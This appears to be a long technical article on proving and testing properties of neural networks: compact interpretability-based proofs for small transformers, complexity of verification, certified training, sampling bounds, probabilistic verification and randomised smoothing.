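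The comparison with π is imperfect because π has infinitely many digits, so checking them can never settle the question. For a network with finitely many inputs, brute force always gives a proof, and the open question is whether a shorter one exists. Cryptographic hash functions, which ARC also mentions, are a closer match. They scramble an input of any length into a short string that looks random. Anyone would guess that about half of all inputs of a given length produce a string starting with 0, and could check this by trying them all, but nobody expects to find a much shorter proof for a good hash function.

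Even simple facts about randomness can take a lot of computation to check. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so features stored along such directions barely interfere with each other. The obvious way to confirm this for 50,000 given vectors is to compare all 1.25 billion pairs. Gross told Filan that a much faster check for arbitrary vectors would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

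Gross and colleagues speculate that in many networks there is no short, humanly understandable reason why random errors don't compound across layers. If they are right, some bounds are weak for reasons other than poor understanding of the network, and better interpretability tools will not improve them. The evidence from the Max-of-4 model is suggestive at most. Its leftover matrices look like noise, but nobody has ruled out structure in them that a cleverer proof could use.

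### What complexity theory adds

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. They did this by turning 3-SAT problems into networks. A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses that each list three conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "A is true" or "B is false". The task is to choose values for the variables so that at least one condition in each clause holds. Every known method that solves all such problems takes exponential time on some of them.

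To turn a formula into a network, we make each variable an input between 0 and 1. For each clause, we add a unit that computes ReLU(1 − a − b − c), where a, b and c are each 1 if the corresponding condition holds and 0 otherwise. This unit outputs 1 if all three conditions fail and 0 if any of them holds. A few more units detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes all these units output 0, so a verifier that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. The 2026 contest included 100 of these networks, with up to 100 variables and a single hidden layer. They were meant to catch bugs in verifiers, since the right answers are known in advance.

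The problem remains hard even when an approximation is enough. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Tsui-Wei Weng, Huan Zhang and colleagues (2018) studied the smallest change to an input that alters a network's answer, measured by adding up the sizes of the changes to all the input's components. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always estimate this smallest change to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of units. For 10,000 units, that factor is about 9.

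Computing a network's exact average output is also hard. If a network outputs 1 for each solution of a formula and 0 for every other input, its average output over all true-or-false inputs is the fraction of inputs that are solutions. This fraction is above zero only if the formula has a solution, so computing it exactly is at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists.

These results all concern the time needed to find an answer, whereas this discussion measures proofs by the time needed to check them. Even by that measure, unless the complexity classes NP and co-NP are equal, which most researchers doubt, some networks satisfy a property, such as safety, but have no short proof of it in any proof system.

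The theorems imply very little about any one trained network, however. They describe how the difficulty of verification grows over all possible networks, including ones built to encode puzzles, and a particular network may be easy. Some special architectures have fast verification algorithms. Networks that compute the same function can also differ in difficulty. Ladner and colleagues describe a tool called Relusplitter that makes a network harder to verify without changing its behavior, by replacing units that were always on or always off with units that can be either.

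NP-completeness also does not explain the weak bounds on the Max-of-4 model's leftover attention term, because computing that term exactly takes only a quarter of a million multiplications. The accuracy bound drops sharply because the proof is designed to avoid even this much computation.

### What exact verifiers can handle

The contests give some idea of how far exact verification gets in practice. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 contest, which had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, with networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

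Verifiers do much better than the complexity results might suggest, but their success rate depends on which questions people submit. One contributor ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, all trained to be easy to verify, and allowed 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 questions overall and 14% of those for the worst network.

The largest network in the contest was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The questions about it involve small changes to individual photographs, in some cases to a single pixel. Under such small changes, many ReLU units stay either on or off, and the network behaves almost like a linear function. A verifier therefore has far fewer cases to consider separately than one would expect from the number of parameters.

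Transformers are harder because they contain more kinds of non-linearity. The contest's vision-transformer benchmark uses two networks with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Its designers made them small on purpose, and the networks classify only about 60% of images correctly. The task is to prove that a network's answer stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range.

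The networks are even smaller when a property must hold everywhere, as a global guarantee requires. One benchmark tests whether a safety condition for a control system holds in every state the system can be in, not just near some examples. Its networks have two to six inputs and between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters, fewer than the Max-of-4 model has.

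## Can proofs be shortened without relaxing the worst case?

Leftover terms make a bound uninformative only if there are enough of them and they are large enough. Researchers can therefore keep the worst-case guarantee and either explain more of the network, so that less is left over, or retrain it until the leftover terms loosen the bound only slightly even in the worst case. Both approaches have worked on small networks, but neither has yet produced an informative bound for a whole language model.

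### A ReLU layer that computes an integral

The Max-of-4 model has no ReLU layer, the kind of component Gross considers hardest to compress. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes such a layer in a one-layer transformer. The model receives two numbers between 0 and 58, a and b, and outputs the remainder when a + b is divided by 59. Its attention is constant, so the interesting computation happens in a layer of 512 ReLU units. The trained model gets all 3,481 possible sums right.

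Earlier researchers had worked out most of the mechanism. The model places each number on several circles, like the hours on a clock face. The circles have different frequencies, so a step of 1 moves a different distance around each. On each circle, the model averages the points for a and b. This average lies in the direction halfway between them, at half the angle for a + b, so the ReLU layer has to double the angle. The earlier work confirmed the doubling by running the model on every input.

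Yip and colleagues found out how the layer does it. Each unit has an input angle φ, which determines when it switches on, and an output angle very close to 2φ, which determines the answers it favours. The input angles spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the units' contributions is then like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per unit, and this area has an exact formula:

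∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π.

Here k is the frequency and c is a candidate answer. The right side is largest when c is the correct sum. With infinitely many units, the layer would double the angle exactly, so the proof only has to bound the error from having 512 units.

To do this, it splits ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 term is linear and fits in a small table. For the |x|/2 term, the curve's slope never exceeds 2, so a rectangle's height is wrong by at most twice the distance to the point where its unit samples the curve. The slope limit is the same for all a, b and c, so adding up these errors in one pass over the units covers every input. The length of this check is proportional to the number of weights, whereas the length of a brute-force check is proportional to the number of weights times the number of inputs.

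The table shows the results for the main model's four frequencies, as a share of the average size of the exact integral.

| Frequency | True error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

A bound below 1 is informative, but these bounds are 11 to 16 times the true error, and they apply to the output of one layer rather than to the model's accuracy. They are loose because the proof can't account for the fact that rectangles that are too tall mostly cancel those that are too short. Gross told Filan that the researchers know which points the model samples but not why those points give such a good approximation. So the difficulty with cancelling errors arises again inside a layer whose purpose is understood.

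The explanation fits many but not all models. Yip and colleagues trained 151 copies, and in 100 of them every unit had the same main frequency on its input and output sides. Those 100 models used 358 frequencies in total, and for 82% of these the true errors were all below 0.1. The median bound on the integration error in those cases was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive method.

Two later papers assume that the units' angles are random. Under this assumption, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) shows that idealised ReLU networks for modular addition almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of units goes to infinity, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar theorem. These theorems establish that the design works, but not how far a particular trained network with 512 fixed angles departs from it.

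### One run that stands for all inputs

Addition modulo 59 is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks with one ReLU layer to combine any two of these rearrangements, so each network has 14,400 possible inputs.

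They found that many of the networks had learned a symmetry of the task. The weights contain small sets of points that change places when a rearrangement acts on them. For S₅, one such set is five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, which are rearranged just as the five objects are. In an idealised network built from these sets, the logit of a candidate answer depends only on how the candidate relates to the correct answer. The correct answer's logit therefore leads the others by the same amount on every input, so a single run is enough to check the idealised network.

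The proof then compares the idealised network with the trained one. For each pair of inputs, it bounds how much the differences between the networks could reduce the right answer's lead. If the lead is 10 and the differences can reduce it by at most 8, the trained network must also be right. The proved accuracy is the share of input pairs that pass this test.

Checking a model this way took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for brute force. The proof established an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 models, but established nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the models and found that 45 of them departed from the explanation in identifiable ways, for instance by lacking some of the required units. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%. On the Max-of-4 model, shorter proofs had always proved a lower accuracy. Here a complete explanation gives a shorter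 proof and often lowers the bound by almost nothing, probably in part because errors have little chance to compound in a network with one hidden layer.

An earlier explanation of the same networks described each unit as treating certain blocks of rearrangements alike. A proof based on this explanation gave a bound of 0% for every model. Its proposers had tested it by intervening on the networks' internals, and the results seemed to fit. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a model for which the explanation could not be true and saw changes in the same direction. Trying to prove the explanation exposed a gap that the interventions had missed, although Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a proof may also fail because its bounds are needlessly pessimistic.

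The group proof is only three times faster than brute force at this size, although in theory its length grows more slowly by a factor of the group's size, here 120. It still considers every pair of inputs, so its length grows at least as fast as the number of inputs, unlike that of the cubic proof for the Max-of-4 model. The method of bounding errors carried over from one network to the next, but each network needed a new explanation. Gross told Filan that the techniques from the Max-of-4 proofs reappeared unchanged in both later projects, and that nearly all of the group proof's length goes into comparing the trained network with the ideal one.

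### Letting a crosscoder supply the explanation

A crosscoder might remove the need to write each explanation by hand. It reconstructs a network's activations at every layer from a single list of features. The main crosscoder in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* has 1,536 features, with about 20 active at once.

The proposed proof bounds a network's average loss (its prediction error) over a dataset. It stores the active features for every data point and computes the loss from the reconstructed last layer, which skips the layers in between. It then has to show that the reconstruction is close to the network's real activations. At the first layer it compares the two directly. After that it uses a rule for each layer:

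error after the layer ≤ K × (error before the layer) + new error,

where K is the most by which the layer can enlarge a difference between two inputs. If K were 2 at each of ten layers, a starting error of 0.01 could grow to about 10 even if no layer added anything new.

The new error is the gap between a layer's output on the reconstructed activations and the crosscoder's reconstruction of the next layer. To avoid measuring it on every data point, the proof runs the features through the layer one at a time and adds up the results. This would be exact for a linear layer, but not for one with ReLU. Suppose one feature adds 1 to a unit's input and another subtracts 1. Separately they produce 1 and 0, which add up to 1, but together they produce 0.

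The proof treats each unit as if it responded only to the strongest active feature and counts the rest as error. Which feature is strongest depends on what else is active, so the proof has to compare every pair of features. It doesn't need to compare triples, because adding up the pairwise errors gives a valid bound. Considering larger sets would tighten the bound but lengthen the proof.

For 1,536 features there are about 1.2 million pairs. The crosscoder was trained on 2.1 million stories, each many words long, so a proof that checks the pairs would probably still be shorter than one that runs the network on every story. But larger crosscoders have many more pairs, and Gross conceded to Filan that the method's proofs might be no shorter than brute force.

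The size of the errors is the more immediate problem. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30% of the features' combined effect on a unit, so the proof has to treat most of what reaches the unit as error. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* adds a training penalty that discourages features from acting on the same unit. This changes the explanation without changing the network. The penalty raised the strongest feature's share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, and to 92% with a 25% increase in reconstruction error. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit of the second layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovers, compared with 10% without a penalty. A stronger penalty halved the quality of the full reconstruction at that layer.

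Even with these improvements, the bound for the whole model is still vacuous. The crosscoder also misses a lot: even with all features in use, the reconstruction recovers more than 90% of performance in the first layer but only 13% in the last. The explicit formula for interactions covers only the MLP layers. However, the penalty has similar effects on models across three orders of magnitude in size, which is encouraging for the crosscoder as a research tool.

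### Retraining the noise away

Gross does not expect short proofs about deployed models unless someone is willing to change the models. He told Filan that the biggest obstacles involve randomness, and he distinguishes two kinds of small terms. Some do nothing useful anywhere in the network, while others are side effects of a circuit that matters elsewhere, so removing them would break that circuit.

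Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, might shrink the useless terms. In the Max-of-4 model, the query and key matrices serve only to set attention, and their leftovers seem to do nothing. The quickly computed bound of 97 on the leftover attention term is proportional to each of the four leftover matrices. If fine-tuning made the query and key leftovers ten times smaller, the bound would drop a hundredfold, to about 1, while the attention to neighbouring numbers differs by about 7. The embeddings are harder to clean up because the model also uses them to copy the chosen number.

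This calculation is an illustration, not an experiment. Gross was advising projects on such fine-tuning when he spoke to Filan. In his Topos Institute talk, he listed it as one possible remedy for noise, along with sampling and heuristic arguments, and listed the exponential growth of errors with depth as a separate open problem.

There is indirect evidence that fine-tuning can simplify much larger networks. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes using fine-tuning to remove layer normalisation from language models up to the size of GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion weights. This would make a proof easier to construct, since the Max-of-4 proofs depend on the absence of layer normalisation. However, removing it doesn't require bounding anything, and the models keep their MLP layers.

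Small terms can also matter. In the modular-addition model, the main mechanism gives a weak signal on a circle where a and b lie nearly opposite each other. Yip and colleagues noticed that most units also respond slightly to twice the main frequency, which strengthens the right answer in those cases. Training this response away as noise might have made the model less reliable or led it to compensate in another way. A proof about the retrained network also wouldn't apply to the original.

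### Replacing luck with design

For side effects that cannot be removed, Gross suggests derandomisation, or replacing something that works by chance with something that works by construction. His example is the nearly perpendicular random vectors mentioned earlier, which a proof would have to compare pair by pair.

Mathematicians know how to choose vectors for which a formula settles the question. Take a prime number p and let each vector be a list of p complex numbers whose x-th entry is

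exp(2πi(ux² + vx)/p) / √p,

where u and v each run from 0 to p − 1. This gives p² vectors, and the overlap between any two (the absolute value of their inner product, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for identical ones) is never more than 1/√p. For p = 227 there are 51,529 vectors and the overlap is at most 0.066. With the same number of random vectors of this kind, the largest overlap would be several times higher.

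Comparing every pair would take about 300 billion multiplications. With the theorem, it is enough to check that each vector follows the formula, which requires reading about 12 million numbers. The guarantee still covers the worst case, and it is tighter than we would get by chance.

It is difficult to get a network to use such vectors, because training places features wherever they reduce the loss, and features with related meanings may work better close together than at prescribed angles. Gross told Filan that he had found no fundamental obstacle to reorganising networks in this way, but he was describing a direction for research. It is unknown how much capability the networks would lose.

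### Training with the bound in view

Certified training has a longer record. It adjusts a network's weights to do well on a computed worst case, whereas ordinary training uses the examples themselves. Sven Gowal, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) did this with interval propagation in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. At each training step, they computed an interval for each output that covered all images within a distance ε of the example, and trained the network to give the right answer even if every output took the least favourable value in its interval.

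Interval propagation gives very loose bounds on most networks, but here training adapts the network to the method. It would heavily penalize the network in the earlier 20-layer example for its very wide intervals, pushing it towards weights that don't depend on large terms cancelling. In principle this rules out few functions, because Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved in 2020 that any continuous function on a bounded region can be approximated as closely as desired by a ReLU network for which interval propagation is nearly exact.

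Finding such a network by training is harder. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, Alessandro De Palma, Rudy Bunel and colleagues (2024) report some of the best results. On handwritten digits, accuracy is about 99%, and the verifier proves robustness for about 98% of test images when each pixel may change by up to a tenth of its range. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, ordinary networks exceed 90% accuracy. The certified network reaches about 80%, with 63% of images proved robust, when each colour value may change by up to 2/255 of its range. At 8/255, these figures fall to about 53% and 35%.

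Making a network robust lowers its accuracy, but that doesn't seem to explain most of this drop. Aleksander Madry and colleagues (2018) trained a larger network against simulated attacks of the same 8/255 size, without requiring proofs, and it kept an accuracy of 87%. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from making the network easy to verify. Certified training shows that designers can make worst-case bounds informative while keeping them quick to compute, but mainly for small classifiers and for the neighbourhoods of individual inputs. Robustness around individual inputs is a much narrower property than good performance over a whole distribution.

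### Networks with few connections

Another option is to leave out most of the network's connections. The worst case for 10,000 small terms with random signs was about 100 times the typical total, but for ten terms it is only about three times the typical total. Worst-case bounds should therefore be less pessimistic for a network in which each unit has few inputs, and researchers would also have fewer interactions to explain.

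Leo Gao, Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models of this kind in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They forced nearly all weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest circuits that could perform simple tasks on Python code, such as closing a string with the right type of quotation mark. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with equal prediction quality.

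The researchers tested the circuits by replacing everything outside them with average values. A proof would need a pessimal ablation instead, which they didn't attempt, so the benefit for proofs is plausible but untested. A sparse model also took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of equal ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights. Even a successful proof would therefore cover a far weaker model than the same amount of computation could otherwise produce.

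## What does a guarantee for most inputs, or for the average input, cost and cover?

The proofs and certificates so far leave no chance of error. Gross and colleagues prove a bound on average accuracy, and certified training produces proofs that no small change to an image alters the network's answer. Someone who accepts a small risk of being wrong can instead run the network on random inputs and count the failures, which is much simpler and requires no understanding of the network.

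### Random testing

Draw N inputs independently from a distribution D and give each run a score between 0 and 1. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the average score in the sample exceeds the true average by ε or more with a probability of at most exp(−2Nε²). To keep this probability below δ, we need

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.01 and δ set to one in a million, the formula requires about 69,000 runs of the Max-of-4 model, compared with 16.8 million for brute force. If the model gets 99.92% of the sample right, its accuracy on uniformly drawn sequences is at least 98.92%, unless the sample was a one-in-a-million fluke. The cubic proof establishes a lower bound of only 95.3%.

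The formula does not depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs. For the models that find the largest of twenty numbers, the same 69,000 runs would establish about 98.5%, whereas the cubic proof gives 88.4% and brute force is infeasible. Increasing the confidence by reducing δ to one in a trillion only doubles the number of runs. Greater precision requires many more runs. An ε of 0.001 takes 6.9 million, and an ε of 0.0005 takes more runs than brute force.

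For this tiny and well-understood model, however, a proof can take less computation than a good test, although the proof establishes a lower accuracy. Gross and colleagues count 2⁴⁷ operations for brute force. At the same rate per run, 69,000 test runs take about 2³⁹ operations, thousands of times more than the 2²⁵ of the cubic proof. A more efficient program would narrow the gap.

The guarantee from testing is probabilistic, and the randomness comes from the choice of test inputs, so the checker has to choose them. Picking only sequences the model gets right is legitimate in a case-by-case proof but would make a random test worthless. Testing many models also raises the chance that one of them scores well by chance. Covering all 151 copies of the Max-of-4 model at once with the same δ takes about 94,000 runs per copy.

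If a network passes all N tests, we can make the stronger claim that its failure rate is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because a network with a true failure rate of p passes N tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, or about exp(−pN), which drops to 5% when pN is about 3. For 69,000 tests without a failure, the limit is about 1 in 23,000. A typical Max-of-4 model would fail about 55 of those tests, so the rule wouldn't apply to it.

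The 95% is a property of the test, since the network's failure rate is a fixed number. If that rate were exactly 3/N, a test of N inputs would still find no failures about one time in twenty. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million inputs takes three million runs without a failure, so very rare failures require other methods.

### What a proof adds to a sample

A proof of accuracy may still be useful even though sampling gives such a tight figure. Filan suggested to Gross that a network might behave very badly on some hard-to-find subset of inputs, and Gross agreed that proofs are meant to handle such edge cases.

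The cubic proof still allows about 790,000 failures and the random test about 180,000, and neither bound identifies which sequences fail. But the proof also lists the sequences it covers. Someone who cared about the others could run the model on just those, using about a twentieth of the compute that brute force needs, and would then know every failure. After a random test, we know nothing definite about any sequence outside the sample.

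Gross's second reason is that a proof gives automated interpretability a target it cannot game. His example is an OpenAI project in which one language model wrote explanations of another's neurons. Gross liked the work but found it hard to say how far to trust the explanations. Testing the explained network wouldn't help, because its accuracy is the same whether the explanations are right or wrong.

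The second reason is the stronger one for accuracy bounds. Sampling is enough for anyone who only wants to know a network's average accuracy.

### Random noise instead of an attacker

Probabilistic verification lies between testing and worst-case proof. It bounds the probability that a network violates some property on an input drawn from a stated distribution over an input region.

An early method takes the output of an ordinary worst-case verifier and reads a probability off it. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, start from the linear bounds described earlier. For an image x and a wrong answer, the verifier supplies coefficients aᵢ and a constant such that the right answer's lead is never less than a linear function of the pixels, anywhere in the region. Let μ be the value of this function at the original image. If an attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, the answer is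 safe when

μ > ε · Σ|aᵢ|.

Now suppose that the changes are random instead, independent from pixel to pixel and equally likely to go up or down. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the probability that the wrong answer wins by exp(−μ² / (2ε² Σaᵢ²)). To keep this below 0.01%, it is enough that

μ ≥ 4.3 · ε · √(Σaᵢ²).

For an image of 784 pixels with equal coefficients, the first condition requires a lead of 784 units and the second only about 120. The second requires less because random signs mostly cancel, as in the example of 10,000 small terms.

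The measured gains are smaller than this suggests. The table shows the largest ε that Weng and colleagues could certify, averaged over ten images, for networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or small photographs (CIFAR-10).

| Network | Every change | At least 99.99% of changes | At least 5% of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 0.0582 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 0.0130 |
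| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 0.00265 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 |

Letting the guarantee fail for 0.01% of the changes enlarges ε by 76% for the shallowest of these networks and by 11% for the deepest. Letting it fail for nearly all the rest barely enlarges ε further. The linear function has to be a valid bound over the whole region, and the bound loosens quickly as the region grows, especially in deep networks. The method averages over the noise in the pixels but still assumes the worst case for the ReLU units, which causes most of the looseness in deep networks.

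### Counting the bad inputs

A standard verifier returns a single counterexample, which does not show whether failures are common. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) ask how many inputs violate a property, and divide this count by the number of inputs in the region to get the violation rate. In their toy example, a network with two input variables, each rounded to two decimals, violates its property on 8,951 of 10,201 possible inputs, a rate of 87.7%.

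Counting the inputs for which a neural network violates a property is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT puzzle. One exact method uses a verifier to check whether a region contains any violation and whether it contains any safe input. If it contains both, the method cuts the region in half and repeats. For networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 units, the method took between three and four hours. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

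Their faster method, CountingProVe, follows one random path through the halves:

1. Sample some violations and cut the region so that about half of them fall on each side.
2. Keep one side, chosen by a coin flip, and discard the other.
3. After s cuts, when the region is small enough, count its violations exactly and multiply by 2ˢ.

Each violation survives all the coin flips with probability 2⁻ˢ, so the estimate is right on average even if the cuts are badly placed. Such an estimate can exceed the true count by a factor of 2^β with probability at most 2^(−β). Marzari and colleagues therefore divide each estimate by 2^β, repeat the procedure t times and keep the smallest result. This is a valid lower bound with probability at least 1 − 2^(−βt), which is just over 99% for their β = 0.02 and t = 350. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound on the number of violations.

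For one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and six layers of 50 units, CountingProVe bounded the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22% after four hours. By Hoeffding's bound, about 13,000 random runs would give an equally narrow interval with 99% confidence, and they would take only seconds on a network this small. Both guarantees are probabilistic, so CountingProVe has no clear advantage over random testing at these violation rates.

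### Bounds that are certain

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) removes the chance of error. Its algorithm divides the input region into boxes and runs a worst-case verifier on each. If the verifier proves that a whole box is safe or that a whole box is unsafe, the algorithm adds the box's probability to the matching total. It splits undecided boxes and tries again, starting with the most probable. The true violation rate always lies between the unsafe total and one minus the safe total, so a user can stop at any time and still have valid bounds.

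The next table gives their bounds on the violation rate of three ACAS Xu networks under uniformly distributed inputs. The exact rates come from another tool, which ran on faster hardware.

| | Network 4,3 | Network 4,9 | Network 5,8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0.00–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| Bounds after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| Bounds after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
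| Exact rate | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time for exact rate | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |

About 730,000 random runs of the first network would give an interval as narrow as the one-hour computation does, with a one-in-a-million chance of error. The one-hour computation removes that chance of error and also produces a map of the input region, with most of the probability in boxes known to be safe or unsafe. Marzari and colleagues suggest using such a map to block unsafe actions while the system runs, or to add the unsafe inputs to its training data.

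The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Boetius and colleagues tested this on networks that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They checked a fairness condition that compares how often the network predicts a high income for women and for men. With a layer of ten units, the algorithm took less than half an hour for up to seven input variables but more than an hour for eight. With four variables, enlarging the layer to 10,000 units made little difference. They caution that the larger networks may not have learned anything more complicated than the small ones.

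Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use inputs sampled near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour to decide where to cut the boxes. On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, their method took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes and left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability undecided. Simply halving the boxes did not finish within two hours on any of these networks.

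A controller for landing a rocket, with nine inputs and five layers of 20 units, was harder. In four tests, the method stopped within 34 seconds but left 8%, 23%, 27% and 65% of the probability undecided. A bound that leaves 65% undecided gives very little information about the controller. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the growth in the number of boxes is still a problem for their method.

An image has hundreds or thousands of inputs, too many for boxes to work. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, instead split on whether individual ReLU units are on or off, as exact verifiers do. They added Gaussian noise to images and asked whether the network keeps its answer with a probability of at least 95%, allowing two minutes per question. For digit classifiers with ten hidden layers of 256 units, their better variant settled 97% of the questions, while PROVEN and the algorithm of Boetius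 and colleagues each settled 17%. With 1,024 units per layer, the figures were 57% and 7%. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs, boxes did better, settling 92% of the questions against 48% for BaB-prob.

Splitting on units requires the probability that Gaussian noise turns a particular set of units on and off, which is usually harder to compute than the probability of a box. Wang and Tsiotras estimate it by sampling, with confidence above 99.99% on nearly all problems. Sampling brings back the chance of error that verification was supposed to remove. If noise never changes the network's answer for some image, 180 random runs are enough to establish the 95% figure with the same confidence.

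### Adding noise on purpose

Randomised smoothing uses sampling to get a guarantee against an attacker, which ordinary random testing cannot give. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard form of this guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method turns a classifier into a smoothed one, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common answer.

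Suppose that the original network gives answer A on at least a share p_A of all noisy copies, and any other answer on at most a share p_B. Then the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.32.

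When p_B = 1 − p_A, the formula follows from the least robust classifier with a given p_A. This classifier outputs A on one side of a flat boundary and something else on the other. Moving the image a distance r straight towards the boundary lowers the share of A from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. The share reaches one half when r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is the radius in the formula. Every other classifier with the same p_A keeps its majority for A at least that far. Because the theorem already covers the worst classifier, applying it requires no information about the network's weights or its unexplained parts.

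Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies of the image, with a 0.1% chance of error. The resulting guarantee covers every change to the image within the certified radius, but it can be wrong if the random noise happens to be unrepresentative. Even if the network classifies all 100,000 copies the same way, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, and doubling it would take hundreds of trillions of copies.

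The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the network, so the method works on much larger classifiers than certified training does. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a smoothed network with about 25 million weights classified 67% of test images correctly. For 49%, it was correct and had a certified radius of at least 0.5. That radius is small, because a change of 0.5 spread evenly over an image's 150,528 colour values alters each by about a third of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

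The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network may still change its answer after a tiny change to the image, so a user who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed version, which runs the network many times per answer. More noise gives larger certified radii but obscures the images. At a radius of 1, the best result certified 37% of images, using a network whose ordinary accuracy had dropped to 57%.

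### Which distribution?

In randomised smoothing, the designer adds the noise and so knows its distribution exactly. The other guarantees depend on an assumed distribution of inputs, and they can fail completely if the actual inputs are distributed differently.

The Max-of-4 model, for example, copies small numbers unreliably. A model could get every sequence made up only of numbers below 7 wrong and still be 99.92% accurate on uniformly drawn sequences. Its accuracy would be zero for a user whose numbers all lie between 0 and 6.

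If no input is more than c times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of c. When each number is twice as likely to be even as odd, c is (4/3)⁴, or about 3.2, so a failure rate of 0.08% stays below 0.26%. When the numbers all lie between 0 and 6, c is about 7,000, so the bound exceeds 100% and gives no information.

Certified boxes can be reused when the input distribution changes, whereas a random test usually has to be rerun on fresh inputs. If every input in a box is safe, the box remains safe under any distribution, and only its weight changes. A user can therefore reweight the boxes, like the groups of sequences in the proofs of Gross and colleagues, though the bound may be weak if the new distribution puts a lot of weight on undecided boxes.

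Verification has the drawback of needing the distribution as a formula. The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues must compute the exact probability of any box, which is possible for uniform and Gaussian inputs and for some richer statistical models. For the census example, they fitted such a model to the data. The resulting bound is certain for people drawn from the fitted model, but its accuracy for real people depends on how well the model fits.

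Random testing needs only examples, so it is the practical choice for photographs or text, where nobody can write the distribution down. A company could test a language model on a random sample of last month's conversations and apply Hoeffding's bound. The result would hold for last month's users but might not hold for next month's, who may ask about other things or may have learned which questions make the model fail.

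## Can a randomised check shorten a proof about fixed weights?

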